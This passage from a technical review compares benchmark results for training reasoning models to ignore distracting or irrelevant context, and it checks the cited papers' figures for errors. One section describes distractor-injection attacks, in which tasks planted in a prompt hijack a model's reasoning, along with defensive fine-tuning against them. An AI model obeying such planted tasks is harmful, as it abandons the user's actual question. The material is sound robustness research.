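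The extra reward matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same. Suppose all three answers to a question are correct, but only one cites the hint. If a citation earns as much reward as a correct answer, the rewards are 2, 1 and 1 instead of 1, 1 and 1. The answer with the citation then has an advantage of about 1.4 and the others about −0.7, so training favors answers that draw on the right text.

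### What each fix recovered

The table gives the harmonic means on distracted questions. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Distractor | No fix | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | RL, answer only | RL with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| | Unrelated chats | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
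| | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 (probably 44.6) |
| | Unrelated chats | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| | Unrelated chats | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

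RARE had the best average in all nine rows, and the answer-only reward came second in eight. The prompt made little difference to either Qwen model. RARE raised Qwen3 30B's scores by 1.1 to 2.8 points, and the answer-only reward alone raised them by 0.7 to 0.9.

The paper reports a score of 55.5 for RARE on Qwen3 4B with random documents, a 55% improvement. But the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is about 44.6, a 25% improvement. Their ordinary mean is 51.0, so 55.5 matches neither mean. The January 2026 version also has an error in the caption of the results table, which says that the rows for each fix show improvements over the baseline when they show the scores.

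The paper gives a clean score for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B measured in the same way, so the gap closed can be calculated. The table shows the result for random documents, using both the paper's harmonic mean and an ordinary mean of the same scores.

| Fix | Harmonic mean | Gap closed | Ordinary mean | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean questions | 32.4 | – | 48.5 | – |
| None, distracted questions | 11.6 | 0% | 36.2 | 0% |
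| Prompt | 12.0 | 2% | 39.7 | 29% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | −13% | 41.3 | 42% |
| RL, answer only | 19.5 | 38% | 42.6 | 52% |
| RL with RARE | 23.9 | 59% | 45.2 | 74% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowers this model's average score under the harmonic mean but raises it under a different averaging method. It raised the model's scores on five of the 11 sets, by up to 25.7 points, but lowered its Retail score from 1.7 to 1.1. This drop amounts to less than one task, but without it the harmonic mean would have been 12.1 instead of 8.9, slightly better than with no fix.

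The order of the two reinforcement learning methods doesn't change, which makes their advantage more believable. Supervised fine-tuning also did clearly worse than no fix on both Qwen models, neither of which has any scores near zero. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites a model's existing abilities.

The prompt's gain with hard negatives on the 8B model is also misleading. The model's average more than doubled, from 6.3 to 14.4, largely because its Retail score rose from 0.8 to 3.5, or from about one task to four. But its score fell from 21.1 to 13.2 on SealQA and from 22.0 to 10.0 on TauBench Airline.

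### Why the Qwen gains are hard to interpret

The share of the gap that RARE closed can't be calculated reliably for the Qwen models, because the scores before training differ between the paper's two sets of results. With random documents, Qwen3 4B scored 60.0 on AIME in the first set and 18.7 in the second. With hard negatives, Qwen3 30B scored 28.0 on MultihopRAG in the first set and 61.0 in the second. The researchers may have used different model versions or settings. If the clean score of 58.8 for Qwen3 30B still applied, RARE would have closed 12% to 16% of the gap.

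The gains may have been small because the training text was too short. Reinforcement learning used prompts of at most 4,096 tokens, while most distractors in the test were over 12,000. Rodionov and colleagues' fine-tuning also helped much less when the unrelated conversation was longer than the training passages. A larger model may also have less to learn from being rewarded for finding the useful passage, because it can already do this.

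RARE also requires training questions with the useful passage labeled. Designers of a search system might have such data, because they can mark the passage that contains the answer. These labels would be harder to collect for the fruit-counting questions or Oliver's kiwis, where the useful information is the question itself.

The study did not test voting over repeated samples or a separate step that deletes irrelevant passages, the two training-free fixes that recovered the most accuracy on older models. Its results therefore show that some prompts and context tools fail, but they do not show that training is the only fix that works.

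The paper did test where the distractor goes, which takes no extra compute to change. Putting unrelated chats after the question caused the largest drop in accuracy, because the model tended to answer the last message it saw. The paper recommends putting the question at the end. This advice is best supported for chats, since accuracy also fell when documents and hard negatives came before the question.

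### Clean inputs and compute

The paper says that RARE raises scores on clean questions too. It shows this in a chart without giving scores in the text, so the gap that remains between clean and distracting questions after training can't be calculated. The paper suggests that clean examples in the training data helped, and that learning to ignore distractors may make a model better at reading any prompt.

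Some of the gain on distracted questions looks like general improvement. After training with RARE, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 39.1 on GPQA with random documents, above the untrained model's 30.0 on clean questions. Training with the answer-only reward gave almost the same score, 38.8. Measuring how much of the gap between clean and distracted accuracy was closed therefore overstates how much these models learned to handle distractors.

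Training used 16 Nvidia A100 chips with 40 GB of memory each. For the two smaller models, four chips went to the model being trained and four to the model that graded its answers. The 30B model needed eight chips for itself. The paper doesn't report how long training took, so we can't estimate how many questions a model would have to answer before training used less compute than voting. A model trained with RARE answers in one call, and the only extra text it writes is the section for useful information.

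### Training against injected tasks

An injected task is an instruction to do something other than answer the user's question, such as solving a logic puzzle, and someone usually plants it to change the output. Irrelevant information contains no instruction, though it also draws the model's reasoning away from the question. A model could learn to refuse a planted task and still subtract an irrelevant rent figure from Lucy's bank balance.

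Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, found that injected tasks can do far more damage than irrelevant text. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of academic questions, fell from 89.2% to under 1% with every type of task they injected. By comparison, random documents lowered R1's GPQA score by only 5.1 points on NoisyBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up much better against injected tasks, falling from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%. Simple arithmetic did about as much harm as competition math.

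To train a defense, the researchers injected tasks into ordinary prompts and collected answers from three reasoning-trained models. They kept about 5,100 correct, undistracted answers for supervised fine-tuning. They also made 1,500 pairs of a good answer and a distracted one for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

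The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Redux. The gap closed, in brackets, and the scores without a fix are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Clean, no fix | Injected task, no fix | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 80.3 | 13.7 | 60.7 (71%) | 60.6 (70%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0 | 4.5 | 55.8 (65%) | 57.8 (67%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 | 7.2 | 54.5 (70%) | 55.1 (71%) |
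| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 63.2 | 30.2 | 38.5 (25%) | 39.0 (27%) |

Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement. DPO alone changed these scores by less than a point. Supervised fine-tuning closed 93% of Qwen3 4B's gap on the MATH benchmark, but raised the model's accuracy by only 3.2 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

These percentages are approximate. The scores without a fix don't match the averages from the paper's main experiment, where Qwen3 4B scored about 25% on MATH with injected tasks, compared with 42.8% in the defense experiment. The reported rise in DeepSeek-Llama 8B's IFEval accuracy from 18.5% to 56.6% after adding DPO also looks like a misprint, since DPO added less than 5 points in every other case.

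The main results don't include accuracy on prompts without injected tasks after the training, so its effect on clean inputs is unknown. On MMLU-Redux prompts with injected tasks, Qwen3 8B averaged 2,181 tokens after both stages of training, compared with 1,790 on clean prompts before training. Phi-4-reasoning-mini answered most questions correctly but averaged 12,141 tokens, 5.6 times its clean-prompt average of 2,183 before training.

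Supervised fine-tuning worked for Zhang and colleagues but did badly on NoisyBench. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues discarded questions that every model got right and kept the answers their graders rated highly. They also trained on the same kinds of injected tasks that they tested, whereas on NoisyBench the benefit would have had to carry over to new distractors and 11 different test sets. No study has tried both training sets on the same benchmark.

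Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning makes models easier to distract. They compared OLMo 2 7B with and without a final training stage that rewards correct answers, and concluded that the stage reduces resistance to injected tasks. In their results table, however, the version labeled as having the stage scored 9.7% when arithmetic tasks were added to the academic questions, and the other scored 0.7%. The table's caption matches the text, so the column labels are probably swapped. If so, rewarding only the final answer can make a model easier to mislead, which would fit RARE's advantage over the answer-only reward. This is weak evidence until someone corrects the table.

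### Questions with pictures

Prompts also help only a little when the question comes with an image. *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces I-ScienceQA, which has 8,100 questions adapted from an existing set of school science questions. They fall into four groups, which add an unrelated picture, insert an unrelated picture next to the original, add a distracting hint, or insert distracting text into a real hint. GPT-3.5 wrote the distracting text.

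The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for three reasoning-trained models and for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general model.

| Model | Picture added | Picture inserted | Hint added | Text inserted in hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| VL-Rethinker 7B | +0.3 | +6.2 | −5.8 | −1.3 |
| MM-EUREKA 7B | −1.1 | +6.6 | −6.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −2.3 | +6.6 | −7.0 | −3.1 |

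Added hints did the most harm, and reasoning training gave the two 7B models little protection against them. OpenAI's o4-mini lost at most 1.9 points, so a fix could recover almost nothing. The gains of more than 6 points from an inserted picture are odd, since a distracting picture shouldn't make a question easier. Something else about the altered images, such as their size, may have helped the three 7B models.

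Some of the added text is false as well as irrelevant. One question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny begins by claiming that the Earth is flat. A false claim that a model stops to dispute is a different kind of distraction from a stray number.

Liu and colleagues report that changing the prompt or using a more robust image encoder (the part of the model that processes pictures) gave limited improvements, which varied by model and task. They report that fine-tuning on data with distractions appeared more effective. This ranking matches the NoisyBench results for reinforcement learning but is the opposite of the results there for supervised fine-tuning of the Qwen models.
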